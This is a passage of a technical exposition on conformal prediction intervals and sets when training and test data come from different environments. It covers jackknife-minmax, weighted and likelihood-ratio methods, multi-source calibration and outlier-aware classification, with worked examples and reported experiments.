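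Suppose that the intervals miss exactly ten of the new hospital's 99 patients, one too many for 90% coverage. To beat a training hospital, the new hospital needs ten patients whose errors exceed that hospital's Sₑ. If one of the ten missed patients is an exception for that hospital, at most nine of them have errors that large. Each of the nine training hospitals can have such an exception among the ten patients. If no other patients make up the difference, the new hospital beats none of the training hospitals, so it is not strange even though coverage has failed there.

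The jackknife+ version always has (α, δ)-coverage when 1−δ is large, specifically when δ is at least 1/(m+1) but below 2/(m+1). For these values, the interval runs from the smallest lower value to the largest upper value, so a missed response lies outside all m small intervals. A new hospital with too many misses therefore beats every other hospital. Only one of the m+1 hospitals can do this, and the probability that it is the new one is at most 1/(m+1), which is no more than δ. The jackknife+ interval is also never wider than the minmax interval.

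This calculation fits the experimental result. The tests used five training electrodes, and with five the argument applies when 1−δ is above 67% and at most 83%. Above 83%, the interval is the whole range of possible responses.

### From intervals to sets of labels

In classification, the response is a label such as an animal species, so we need a set of labels instead of an interval. Duchi and colleagues extend both methods to *nested sets*, a family of sets Cτ(x) that can only grow as the threshold τ increases. They replace each observation's error with a score, the smallest τ at which the set contains the response. For the intervals f̂(x) ± τ, the score is the absolute error.

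For a classifier, Cτ(x) can contain every label whose loss is at most τ. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the label's predicted probability. With this loss, τ = 3 keeps all labels with a predicted probability of at least about 5%.

We compute Sₑ and q from the scores as before. The split method returns the set C_q(x) from its single model. The jackknife-minmax returns the union of the m sets from the leave-one-environment-out models, so it keeps a label if at least one model gives it a score of q or less. The proof uses only the fact that a label outside the union has a score above q under every model.

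The same scheme applies to quantile regression, with a score that measures how far a response lies outside the band between the two estimated quantiles. In ordinary regression, the union of the intervals f̂₋ₑ(x) ± q can have gaps, which the minmax interval fills in.

### Fifteen electrodes

In the first experiment, Duchi and colleagues predicted dopamine concentration from an electrode's current at 1,000 voltages. The data come from electrodes exposed to known concentrations between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar. In each of 100 repetitions, they trained ridge regression on five randomly chosen electrodes and tested the intervals on the other ten. They cut off any part of an interval outside [0, 2000] because the range of possible concentrations is known.

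Both methods covered the target share of electrodes, but the intervals were very wide. With α = 0.05, their average length was roughly 1,400 to 2,000, depending on δ. The jackknife intervals were shorter than the split ones.

With so few electrodes, the split method has little to work with. It calibrates on two or three electrodes and trains on the rest, whereas the jackknife trains each model on four and calibrates on all five. The jackknife can also give finite intervals at smaller values of δ. The table shows the smallest δ for which q is finite, if the split method uses half of the environments for calibration (three out of five in the first row):

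| Environments available | Jackknife-minmax | Split method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

At smaller values of δ, q is infinite and the interval is the whole range [0, 2000], whatever α is, so Duchi and colleagues set δ to 0.33 when they studied the effect of α. The guarantee then allows the intervals to fail at a third of new electrodes. Even so, average lengths were between roughly 1,100 and 1,600 as 1−α ranged from 0.5 to 0.9.

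At δ = 0.33, the jackknife's q is the largest of the five values Sₑ, so one unusual electrode can determine the width of the intervals for all the others. A few labelled measurements from the new electrode can reduce this effect by showing how hard that electrode is to predict, as a later section explains.

As 1−δ increased, the average coverage at electrodes where the intervals succeeded rose at some values and fell at others. Raising 1−δ widens the intervals, which increases coverage at electrodes where they already succeeded. But the average then also includes electrodes where they only just succeed, which lowers it.

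The researchers chose the training electrodes at random from the fifteen, so the assumption of exchangeable environments held by design. The eventual purpose is to measure dopamine in the human brain. Success with new electrodes in the laboratory does not guarantee that, because brain recordings do not come from the same population as the laboratory recordings.

### More than two hundred cameras

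In the second experiment, the task is to identify animals in photographs from 219 wildlife cameras. Duchi and colleagues kept only cameras with more than 100 images, and only species that appeared at 5% or more of those cameras, which left 57 labels. In each of 20 repetitions, they chose 50 cameras at random for training and tested on the other 169. The model was ResNet-50, a neural network for image recognition already trained on a large general collection of images.

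This time the split method gave smaller sets than the jackknife. With α = 0.05, the average set contained roughly 25 to 55 of the 57 species, depending on the method and on δ. Such sets rule out some species but would rarely identify an animal. With δ fixed at 0.33 and α varied, the jackknife sets were not much larger than the split ones.

Duchi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of environments. With 50 cameras, the split method has about 25 for training and 25 for calibration, so it loses less by dividing the data. The jackknife still takes a union, keeping a species if any of the 50 networks gives it a low enough loss, so one network's unusual prediction can add a species to the set. It also requires fitting 50 networks in each repetition, compared with one for the split method.

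The explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in model and task as well as in the number of environments, so they do not isolate the effect of that number. Ridge regression gives the same result each time we fit it to the same data, whereas a neural network's results can vary because of random choices in training. For a stable model without such randomness, removing one of 50 environments should change predictions less than removing one of five, so the jackknife's disadvantage could shrink as environments are added. With 50 environments and a stable regression model, the split method may therefore not give shorter intervals.

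Duchi and colleagues also prove that the sets from both methods approach Cτ*(x) at nearly all inputs as the number of observations per environment grows, provided the number of environments grows slowly enough. Here τ* is the smallest threshold for which the sets Cτ*(x) cover at least a share 1−α of observations in at least a share 1−δ of environments. The extra width of the jackknife-minmax disappears in this limit.

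The result assumes that the fitted models converge to a common limit, which is a strong assumption when there are few environments. For example, if the model is the overall average, adding more patients at the same ten hospitals does not make the ten leave-one-hospital-out averages agree, because the hospitals themselves differ. The averages come close to each other only when there are many hospitals.

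### Comparison with methods for a single observation

The two kinds of method have different guarantees, so running them at the same α would not be a fair comparison. Duchi and colleagues instead used a heuristic, looking for the largest δ, for each α, at which the multi-environment method covered a larger share of all test observations than the hierarchical method did. They then compared the size of the sets and the share of environments covered. They compared the jackknife-minmax with the hierarchical jackknife+ on the dopamine data, and the split method with hierarchical conformal prediction on the photographs.

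In both comparisons, the methods had similar set sizes and coverage. The multi-environment sets were slightly larger, which is expected because the matching rule requires them to cover more observations.

The two split methods agree almost automatically. If they use the same fitted model, both return sets from the same nested family and differ only in the threshold, so two thresholds that cover nearly the same share of test observations must give nearly the same sets. Comparing the two jackknife methods is more informative because they combine the predictions differently.

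An analyst could not use this matching rule in practice, because it sets δ using the test responses. The guarantee no longer applies when δ depends on those responses. The comparison does suggest that methods for a single observation also need large sets when the environments differ this much, so large sets are not unique to methods with (α, δ)-coverage.

### Training a model to succeed in every environment

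The methods so far take whatever model the analyst supplies and then choose a threshold. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, instead train a classifier to produce small prediction sets that work in every training environment.

Their criterion applies to each label separately. Suppose that 95% of a patient's tissue images are healthy. Sets that always contain "healthy" and never contain "tumour" cover 95% of the images but find no tumours. To rule this out, they measure the loss of a set predictor h in environment e by its worst label:

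L(h, e) = maxᵧ Pₑ(y ∉ h(X) | Y = y).

The predictor succeeds in an environment if this loss is below a chosen level γ. With γ = 0.1, every label's *recall*, the share of images with that label whose sets contain it, must be above 90%. The aim is to succeed in as many new environments as possible.

Their theory gives conditions under which success in the training environments carries over to new ones. It adapts the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. Here, it is the largest number of environments for which the class can produce every possible pattern of success and failure. If this is a finite number v, then on the order of (v + log(1/η))/ε² training environments are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1−η, the observed share of successes is within ε of the true share for every predictor in the class at once.

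For linear predictors with a single input variable, the VC dimension is at most twice the number of labels. With two or more input variables, it is infinite, because environments can differ in unlimited ways. Tsibulsky and colleagues therefore restrict the environments by assuming that the inputs for each label are normally distributed and that a label's covariance matrix changes only by a scale factor between environments.

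With d input variables and L labels, the required number of training environments is then on the order of

L²(d + log(L/η))/ε².

With enough training environments, any linear predictor that succeeds in all of them fails in at most a fraction ε of new environments, with probability at least 1−η. For two labels, ten inputs, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,500 training environments, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes that the distribution within each training environment is known exactly.

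The jackknife-minmax needs only nine environments to give finite sets with δ = 0.1, for any model and any distributions. But its guarantee is weaker, because it does not hold for each label separately and holds only on average over training sets, whereas the theorem for linear predictors holds for nearly every training set.

Tsibulsky and colleagues propose a practical training method called SET-COVER, which aims for the smallest average set size at which every label reaches the required recall in every training environment. Counts of misses do not change smoothly with the model's parameters, so the method replaces them with penalties that standard training can reduce. In the training objective, each combination of environment and label has its own weight, which rises when recall is below the target and falls when recall is above it. The theorem covers only linear predictors, so it does not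 apply to the neural networks trained this way.

They compared SET-COVER with three alternatives:

- An ordinary classifier predicts one label.
- CDF pooling sets a threshold for each label from calibration environments, aiming for 90% recall on average across environments.
- *Robust conformal* fits one classifier to the pooled data and finds the threshold that gives each label 90% recall in each training environment. It then includes a label if the label passes the threshold of any training environment.

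Robust conformal resembles the split method with q equal to the largest Sₑ, applied to each label separately. But it uses the same environments to fit the classifier and set the thresholds, so the rank argument does not apply.

The table gives results for three image collections: tissue scans from different patients, satellite images from different places and years, and wildlife photographs from different cameras. The first number is the share of new environments in which every label reached 90% recall, and the second is the median, across environments, of the average set size. Both are averages over five runs.

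| Method | Tissue scans (2 labels) | Satellite images (3 labels) | Wildlife (3 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 63%, size 1.00 | 8%, size 1.00 | 71%, size 1.00 |
| CDF pooling | 33%, size 1.24 | 23%, size 1.10 | 73%, size 1.14 |
| Robust conformal | 93%, size 1.79 | 43%, size 1.17 | 86%, size 2.00 |
| SET-COVER | 71%, size 1.05 | 72%, size 1.10 | 82%, size 1.01 |

SET-COVER did best on the satellite images, where it succeeded in far more environments than the ordinary classifier and its sets were only slightly larger. On the tissue scans, its advantage over the ordinary classifier was smaller than the variation between runs. Robust conformal succeeded for more patients there, but mostly by returning both possible labels, which does not help with diagnosis.

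SET-COVER was trained to reach 90% recall in every training environment, but it fell short of that in 18% to 29% of new environments. An analyst who needs a stated limit on how often this happens could apply the split method to the trained model, setting the thresholds with environments not used in training. This would restore (α, δ)-coverage but require holding out some environments.

Tsibulsky and colleagues report much smaller wildlife sets than Duchi and colleagues, who used photographs from the same collection, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Tsibulsky and colleagues kept only the three most common classes, while Duchi and colleagues' sets with 25 or more species came from a problem with 57.

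## Intervals when the test environment is not drawn like the training ones

The guarantees for new environments so far assume the two-layer sampling model, in which the new environment comes from the same population as the training ones. If the training data come from ten city hospitals and the next patient is at a rural clinic, leaving out each hospital in turn only measures how much city hospitals differ from each other, and the clinic may differ from all of them by more. We can still get a guarantee if we know something else about how the clinic relates to the hospitals. The table lists four possibilities.

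| Approach | Assumption about the new environment | What the analyst needs | Guaranteed coverage | Use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | It is closer to some training data than to others | Weights chosen in advance | 1−2α minus a loss that depends on the distances | Leave-one-out |
| Likelihood ratios | Only the distribution of the inputs differs | The ratio of the input densities | 1−2α | Leave-one-out |
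| Worst-case combination | It is one of the training environments or a mixture of them | Labelled data from each one | 1−α | Split |
| Local calibration | Only the distribution of the inputs differs, and some source has similar inputs | Many data near each test input | 1−α minus an approximation error | Split |

### Fixed weights for near and far data

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* introduces a version of the jackknife+ for data that are not exchangeable. The analyst decides in advance how much to trust each training point and gives point i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The normalised weights are

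pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The interval uses the weighted definition of the jackknife+, but point i has weight pᵢ instead of 1/(n+1). The rest of the weight is at plus or minus infinity. If every wᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary jackknife+ interval.

The coverage is at least

1 − 2α − (p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data set changes if we swap point i with the test point. It is a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it is 0.05 if their means are an eighth of a standard deviation apart, and 0.6 if they are 1.7 standard deviations apart.

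If the data points are independent, we can bound dᵢ using the distance t between the distribution of point i and that of the test point:

dᵢ ≤ 2t − t².

This holds because we can draw a value from each of the two distributions so that the values are equal with probability 1−t. The swap has no effect if the values are equal in both positions, which has probability (1−t)², so it has an effect with probability at most 1 − (1−t)² = 2t − t².

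Suppose that we have 50 patients from a hospital near the target, with t = 0.05, and 150 from a hospital far from it, with t = 0.6. We treat the two hospitals as fixed, not as draws from a population, so the patients are independent. Each near patient then has a dᵢ of at most 0.0975, and each far patient one of at most 0.84. With α = 0.05 and a weight of 1 for the near patients, the guarantee depends on the weight of the far patients as follows:

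| Weight of each far patient | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1 points | 24.9% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 26.5 points | 63.5% | 82 |
| 0.01 | 11.7 points | 78.3% | 53 |
| 0 | 9.6 points | 80.4% | 50 |

The effective sample size is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², roughly the number of equally weighted points that would determine the interval as precisely. Ignoring the far hospital gives the best guarantee here, but it leaves only 50 residuals. If the near hospital had only 15 patients, ignoring the far one would put a weight of 1/16 at infinity, which is more than 0.05, so the interval would be the whole real line. Giving each far patient a weight of 0.1 would make the interval finite.

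The weights affect only how we combine the residuals. The models can still learn from both hospitals equally.

An analyst rarely knows the distances, so these guarantees are hard to calculate. The analyst still needs to know which data are closer to the target, and must set the weights without looking at the data they apply to. In an election example, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* predicts how county votes changed by 2020 and weights the counties by how similar their populations were in 2016.

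The bound can also greatly overstate the loss of coverage. The theorem holds with a smaller distance, which compares only the errors in the tournament before and after the swap. If two hospitals differ in inputs that do not affect the errors, the distributions of their patients can be far apart while the loss of coverage is close to zero. Fixed weights also do not lower the guaranteed coverage if the data are exchangeable, since every dᵢ is then zero.

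### Weights for data that change over time

When the distribution changes over time, recent data are usually closer to the test point. A natural choice is a weight of 0.99 for the latest point, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on. If the data are independent and their distribution last changed k steps ago, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

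The analyst may also want the model to give recent data more weight, but the tournament argument requires the fitting procedure to treat the test point and each training point alike. To address this, the analyst picks one of the n+1 points at random, with probabilities equal to the normalised weights. If it is a training point, the fitting procedure treats it as if it had arrived at the time of the test point. The guarantee then has the same form as before. This change usually has little effect on the model, but it could matter if the model relies heavily on the latest observation.

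Simulations in the same paper tested these methods on sequences of 2,000 points with a 90% target. The coefficients of a linear relationship either stayed the same, changed suddenly twice or drifted steadily. The table gives average coverage and width:

| Method | No change | Sudden changes | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jackknife+ | 89.9%, width 3.30 | 83.4%, width 5.98 | 83.7%, width 3.72 |
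| Weighted residuals | 90.6%, width 3.38 | 88.1%, width 6.79 | 88.7%, width 4.27 |
| Weighted residuals and weighted fit | 90.6%, width 3.40 | 90.5%, width 4.11 | 90.5%, width 3.44 |

Weighting only the residuals recovered most of the lost coverage by making the intervals wider. Weighting the fit as well gave a better model, so its intervals were narrower than those of the ordinary jackknife+ and still had about 90% coverage.

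A sharper bound holds for contaminated data, where each training point comes from the test distribution with probability 1−ε and from any other distribution with probability ε. If the points are independent and the fitting procedure ignores their order, the jackknife+ interval misses the test response with probability at most 2α/(1−ε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 11.1%, compared with about 29% for the earlier one.

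### Weights from a known shift in the inputs

Fixed weights always leave some loss if the distributions differ. We can avoid this loss under *covariate shift*, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the response given the input stays the same. For example, a clinic may have older patients than the training hospitals, but patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of stays everywhere.

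Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022), in *JAWS*, propose a weighted jackknife+ for this case, called JAW. It uses the likelihood ratio

w(x) = density of x in the test environment / density of x in training.

The interval has the same form as with fixed weights, but now the weights depend on the inputs:

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The weight at infinity is w(x) divided by the same total. Suppose 50% of the training patients and 80% of the clinic's patients are over 60, and nothing else differs. The ratio w is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for older patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for younger ones, so the residual of an older patient counts four times as much as that of a younger one. A constant factor in w cancels, so we only need to know w up to scale.

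If the ratio is correct, coverage is at least 1−2α. To see why, suppose we know all n+1 points but not which one is the test point. Under covariate shift, the test point is point i with probability proportional to w(Xᵢ). If we weight the points by these probabilities, the weighted tournament for the hierarchical jackknife+ again limits the total weight of the strange points to 2α, so the test point is strange with probability at most 2α.

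The theorem assumes the training data are independent draws from one distribution. Pooled hospital data fit this assumption if each patient's hospital is also drawn at random. Leaving out one patient at a time is enough here, because the covariate shift assumption rules out hospital effects that the inputs do not explain.

The method also requires that every input possible in the test environment be possible in training. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, the inputs identified the hospital, so the inputs at a new hospital never occurred in training and no likelihood ratio existed.

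### Experiments with true and estimated ratios

Prinster and colleagues tested JAW on five public data sets with 200 training points and a 90% target. They created the shift by sampling test points with probabilities that increased or decreased exponentially with certain features, and chose its strength so that the effective sample size fell from 200 to about 50. With both neural networks and random forests, JAW's average coverage was above 90% on all five data sets. The ordinary jackknife+ often fell below 90%, but on data about wave energy converters it kept its coverage at every strength of shift they tried. They conjecture that coverage falls when the shift makes hard cases more common, and that rare inputs are not always hard to predict.

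Weighted split conformal prediction, which uses the same ratios, had coverage and interval widths similar to JAW's, but its coverage varied more between repetitions in all ten combinations of data set and model. With neural networks on the wave energy data, the standard deviation of coverage was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for JAW. On the crime data it was 4.4 points, only 0.1 more than JAW's.

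JAW's coverage also became more variable as the shift grew. Prinster and colleagues compared this coverage with that of the ordinary jackknife+, run on unshifted data with as many training points as JAW's effective sample size. The two distributions of coverage were nearly the same, so the smaller effective sample size appears to explain most of the extra variation.

The analyst usually has to estimate the ratio. One way is to collect inputs from the test environment, without responses, and train a classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability p of coming from the test environment, the estimated ratio is p/(1−p), up to a constant factor. Prinster and colleagues did this with logistic regression and with random forests, and the distribution of coverage over 1,000 repetitions was largely the same as when they used the true ratios.

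This was a favourable test for logistic regression, because the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of the inputs, as logistic regression assumes. Random forests did well without this advantage. The analysts also had more than 600 test inputs to learn from, which a newly opened clinic could not supply.

JAW needs n fits, like the jackknife+. Prinster and colleagues also approximate the leave-one-out models from a single fit, which cut the time on one data set from 59 minutes to between 1 and 11 seconds. With this approximation, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the sample grows or the approximation becomes more accurate.

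### When the ratios are wrong

If the ratios are incorrect, JAW's coverage guarantee applies to the wrong test environment. A ratio estimated from separate data corresponds to some distribution of test inputs, and coverage under that distribution is at least 1−2α. Coverage under the true distribution can be lower by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Errors in the ratio can be worse than no weights at all. In the example with 80% older patients at the clinic, suppose that prediction errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 day for younger patients and 3 days for older ones. With many data and a stable model, a 90% target gives:

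| Share of older patients the analyst assumes | Margin in days | Coverage at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 4.60 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.15 | 87% |
| 50% (no weights) | 3.85 | 84% |
| 20% | 2.37 | 65% |

An estimate that moves in the right direction but not far enough still helps, but one that moves in the wrong direction makes the interval much too narrow.

Correct ratios do not help if the covariate shift assumption is false. The clinic may keep its patients longer than city hospitals keep patients with the same recorded inputs, because the clinic's patients live far away. No comparison of inputs can detect this, and reweighting the city patients will not correct it. The analyst needs responses from the clinic or knowledge of how it works.

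### A test point from an unknown source

Sometimes the new patient comes from one of the training hospitals, but the record does not show which one. In this setting, the relation between inputs and responses may differ between hospitals, so pooling the data would ensure coverage only on average over them.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, give a guarantee for every source at once. They split each source into a training part and a calibration part, and compute a p-value for each candidate response y and each source k:

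pₖ(y) = (1 + number of calibration errors in source k at least as large as the error for y) / (1 + number of calibration points in source k).

The method keeps y if the largest of these p-values is at least α. This is the same as taking the union of separate prediction sets, one for each source. The set for the patient's own source contains the response with probability at least 1−α, and adding the other sets cannot lower this. For a mixture of sources, coverage is an average of values that are all at least 1−α, so it is also at least 1−α.

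A source with too few calibration points for a finite interval makes the union useless, because its own set contains every candidate.

The union also tends to be larger than necessary. Suppose that at some input the response is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in one source and 1 in the other. The separate 90% intervals are [−1.64, 1.64] and [−0.64, 2.64], and their union has length 4.29. The union covers almost 95% of the responses in each source, because each interval also covers responses that the other misses. The shorter interval [−1.34, 2.34], with length 3.68, covers 90% in both.

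To get closer to the shortest possible set, Yang and Jin replace the separate errors with a single score that all sources share. If fₖ(y|x) is the density of the response in source k, the smallest set with coverage of at least 1−α in every source at input x contains the values of y for which

λ₁(x)f₁(y|x) + … + λ_K(x)f_K(y|x) > 1,

apart from possible ties at exactly 1. The weights λₖ(x) are nonnegative and maximise

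(1−α) Σₖ λₖ(x) − ∫ max(Σₖ λₖ(x)fₖ(y|x) − 1, 0) dy.

A source that is hard to cover at x gets a positive weight, and a source that the set covers with probability above 1−α gets a weight of zero. At least one source has coverage of exactly 1−α.

In practice, Yang and Jin estimate the densities and weights from the training data, use the negative of the weighted sum as the score, and then calibrate with the largest p-value as before. Poor estimates make the sets larger but do not affect the guarantee.

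### How much the shared score saves

Yang and Jin compared the shared score with the plain union in simulations with three sources, ten inputs and 2,000 points per source. With a 90% target and a linear model, the shared score made the prediction sets 34% smaller for classification and about 22% narrower for regression. The shared score's coverage in the worst source was close to 90%, while the plain union's was above the target. Sets calibrated on a single source were often smaller than the union but covered far too few responses from the other sources.

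The same pattern appeared in three real data sets: satellite images from six regions, wealth in urban and rural areas, and use of health care by white and non-white patients. For the wealth data, calibrating on one type of area gave coverage as low as about 60%. The shared score kept coverage in the worst source close to 90%, with smaller sets than the plain union. For health care, its intervals were on average even shorter than those calibrated on a single group.

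With a shared score, the union is the set given by the largest of the sources' thresholds. The multi-environment split method also uses the largest threshold when δ is as small as possible, but it calibrates on environments not used to train the model. Yang and Jin use every source for both training and calibration, so their guarantee does not extend to a new hospital, even one from the same population.

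Yang and Jin's method splits the data, but the plain union also works with leave-one-out models. For each source, we form a jackknife+ interval using only the residuals from that source. The models can also train on all the other sources, because their data stay fixed in the tournament between points from one source. Each interval covers its own source with probability at least 1−2α, so the union covers every source and every mixture of them at that level. This takes n fits in total. Using the shared score with leave-one-out models would also require relearning the densities and the weights λₖ without each point, and Yang and Jin's 1−α guarantee is for the split version.

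### Calibrating near the test point

The last approach returns to covariate shift, but with several sources and no known ratios. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, use the fact that one source may have many patients similar to the test patient even if the others have few. Their method calibrates on similar patients from the best-matching source:

1. Split each source into a training part and a calibration part, and fit a model to each training part.
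2. Move the test input x to a random point x̃ nearby, for example one drawn uniformly from all points within a distance h.
3. For each source, find the share of training inputs within h of x̃, and choose the source with the largest share.
4. Take the calibration points of that source within h of x̃, and use the ⌈(1−α)(r+1)⌉-th smallest of their r errors as the margin around that source's prediction at x.

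If the chosen hospital has 40 calibration patients within h of x̃, a 90% target uses the 37th smallest of their errors. (The method also allows smooth weights that decrease with distance, which the experiments used.)

The random move makes a guarantee possible. Useful coverage at every exact input is impossible without further assumptions, as explained at the start. But if the test point comes from the source distribution, then its input, given x̃, follows that distribution restricted to the neighbourhood of x̃. This is a covariate shift with a known ratio, so coverage given x̃ is at least 1−α.

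When the test inputs follow another distribution, coverage is only approximate. The guarantee compares the inputs with an *envelope distribution*. At each input, we take the highest of the K source densities, and then divide by the total area B so that the result is a probability density. B ranges from 1 for identical sources to K for sources that do not overlap. In the version with a fixed distance h, coverage is at least

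1 − α − 1/n* − 2Lh(1 + 2G/B) − P(thin),

where

- n* is the smallest number of training points in any source,
- L limits how fast the source and test densities change relative to the envelope,
- G is the largest ratio of the test density to the envelope density,
- P(thin) is the probability that every source has too few inputs near x̃.

A smaller h reduces the term containing L but leaves fewer points for calibration. The test distribution need not be a mixture of the sources, but it cannot include inputs that no source could produce.

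The bound's numerical value is of little use. An analyst would not know L or G, and "too few" means that even the best source has at most a share 2√(2 log(2Kn*)/n*) of its inputs within h. With ten sources and 1,000 training points in each, this share is 28%, so the neighbourhood would have to be very large to hold enough inputs. With 100,000 points in each, it is 3.4%. The formula mainly shows that smooth densities, small neighbourhoods and plenty of data in every neighbourhood help.

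### Why varied sources help

Differences between environments tend to widen the intervals from methods based on exchangeable environments. Under covariate shift, however, differences between the sources' inputs can help. If one hospital treats mostly young patients and another mostly old ones, together they supply close matches for both groups, whereas ten hospitals with identical patients would supply more of the same matches.

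Hore and colleagues tested this with ten simulated sources and five inputs. The sources shared one relation between inputs and response but differed in their average inputs. When the sources were nearly identical and the test inputs moved away from them, coverage rose above the 90% target and the intervals became longer. With more varied sources, coverage stayed close to 90% even for large shifts, and the intervals were noticeably shorter.

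With 5,000 points per source, they compared the method with two other ways of combining local p-values, taking the largest or the average. Both covered close to 100% of responses but gave much longer intervals, while choosing one source gave coverage near 90%. The comparison did not include the shared score that Yang and Jin designed to reduce this excess.

On real data, the method came close to the target on average but not in every source. For satellite images from five regions, its sets had a median size of about 7 out of 62 labels and covered 88.6% of the images, with lower coverage in Asia and Europe. In three panels of the health care survey, coverage was 89.4% to 89.8% overall but only about 88% for white patients. If the aim is equal coverage for known groups, the union over sources has the stronger guarantee, and it does not require the relation between inputs and response to be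 the same in every group.

This method also splits the data, but JAW provides a leave-one-out version for a single source. The likelihood ratio is known given x̃, so JAW with that ratio has coverage of at least 1−2α. With several sources, Hore and colleagues choose the source with the training half and calibrate on the other half, whereas a leave-one-out version would use the same points for both. The choice of source could then depend on the training points in a way that it does not depend on the test point, and the tournament argument would need to account for this asymmetry.

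## What the intervals do at a test point unlike all the training data

Leave-one-out formulas still return an interval, usually a finite one, when the test input is far outside the training data, but the interval's width may barely reflect how unusual the input is. The jackknife interval has the same width everywhere, and the jackknife+ interval is wider at an unusual input only if the leave-one-out models disagree more there. The same is true of the jackknife-minmax interval, whose width is the distance between the lowest and highest leave-one-out predictions plus twice the residual quantile.

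### Five straight lines

Suppose there are five training environments, with inputs around x = 1. The leave-one-environment-out models are f̂₋ₑ(x) = bₑx, with slopes 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the residual quantile is 1. The jackknife-minmax then gives:

| Input x | Range of predictions | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.2 | [−0.1, 2.2] | 2.3 |
| 10 | 9 to 12 | [8, 13] | 5 |
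| 100 | 90 to 120 | [89, 121] | 32 |

The interval at x = 100 is 14 times as wide as at x = 1, but it can still miss the true response. If the true response rises to 10 and then levels off, the intervals miss it from about x = 12.2 onwards. At x = 100, the lower end of the interval is 79 units above the true response. All five models assume a straight line, whichever environment is left out.

Other models may not disagree at all. A regression tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts the average training response in each, so its prediction stays constant beyond its last split. If five trees agree at the edge of the data, they also agree at x = 100 and at x = 1,000,000, and the interval has width 2 at both. These intervals would be right if the response levelled off at the edge of the data but wrong if it kept rising, and we cannot tell from the training data which happens.

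The interval can also be too narrow when the response in each environment is a straight line in x. Suppose each environment has its own slope, and each model uses the average slope of the four environments in its training data. The environments' slopes must then be 1.6, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. At x = 100 their responses would be 160, 120, 120, 80 and 40, and the interval [89, 121] contains only two of these. Because of the averaging, the models' slopes differ by at most 0.3, while the environments' slopes differ by up to 1.2. The residuals reflect the differences between environments, but only at their size near x = 1.

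Leaving out single points can understate the uncertainty even more. Suppose half of 100 training points are at x = 1 and half at x = −1, and the response follows a straight line through the origin plus normal noise of variance 1. We fit a line through the origin by least squares and predict at x = 100. The estimated slope has a standard error of 0.1, so the prediction is typically off by about 10, but removing one point typically moves it by only about 1. At a 90% target, the jackknife+ interval extends about 2.6 on each side and covers about 20% of responses at x = 100. The jackknife-minmax interval covers about a third. The textbook interval for linear regression extends 16.7 on each side and covers 90%, because it relies on the line continuing to x = 100.

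This does not contradict the coverage guarantees, because they hold on average over test points exchangeable with the training points, and an input of 100 never occurs in these training data.

### Misses that the guarantee allows

Hierarchical coverage and (α, δ)-coverage both allow the intervals to fail completely in a small share of environments. An atypical environment may be one of them, even if it comes from the same population as the training environments. Suppose one hospital in 20 is a specialist clinic where every interval misses. The probability that nine randomly drawn training hospitals include no such clinic is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The guarantee still holds on average over new hospitals, but it no longer applies once we know that the new hospital is a specialist clinic.

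### Intervals that are never empty

At the usual levels, neither the jackknife+ nor the jackknife-minmax can return an empty set for an input that resembles nothing in training, though this would be useful. As shown earlier, the jackknife+ interval contains the median leave-one-out prediction whenever α is at most 1/2. The jackknife-minmax interval contains all the leave-one-out predictions.

An empty set would be wrong for a numerical response, since every patient stays for some number of days. In classification, however, the correct label may not be among the known labels. If a wildlife camera photographs a species absent from the training data, every non-empty set of known species is wrong.

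The multi-environment jackknife-minmax for labels can return an empty set only if its threshold is low. With 57 species, the most probable one always has a predicted probability of at least 1/57. Its loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is at most 4.04, so any threshold of 4.04 or more keeps at least one species. Even with a low threshold, the method may still not return an empty set for an input far from the training data, because a classifier can be very confident about such an input.

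Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, illustrate this with two classes and two input variables. They fit a logistic regression that separates the training classes almost perfectly. For test points far from both classes, it assigns most to the first class with high confidence. The model estimates how likely each class is, assuming that one of the two is correct. Far from the boundary between the classes, it gives one of them a high probability, even where there were no training data.

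### A classifier that can return an empty set

Guan and Tibshirani propose a method called BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), which considers each class separately. It needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs as well as the labelled training data:

1. Split both the training data and the test inputs into two halves.
2. For each class, use one half to train a classifier that distinguishes the training inputs of that class from the test inputs.
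3. Apply this classifier to the other half. Drop the class from a test input's set if the input's score is among the lowest, roughly a share α, when ranked with the scores of that class's own training points.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The score for class k estimates fₖ(x) / (fₖ(x) + f_test(x)), where fₖ is the density of the inputs in class k and f_test is the density of all test inputs. Suppose the test data include photographs of a new species that looks like none of the known ones. At these photographs, f_test is positive and every fₖ is close to zero, so all the scores are low and the set is empty.

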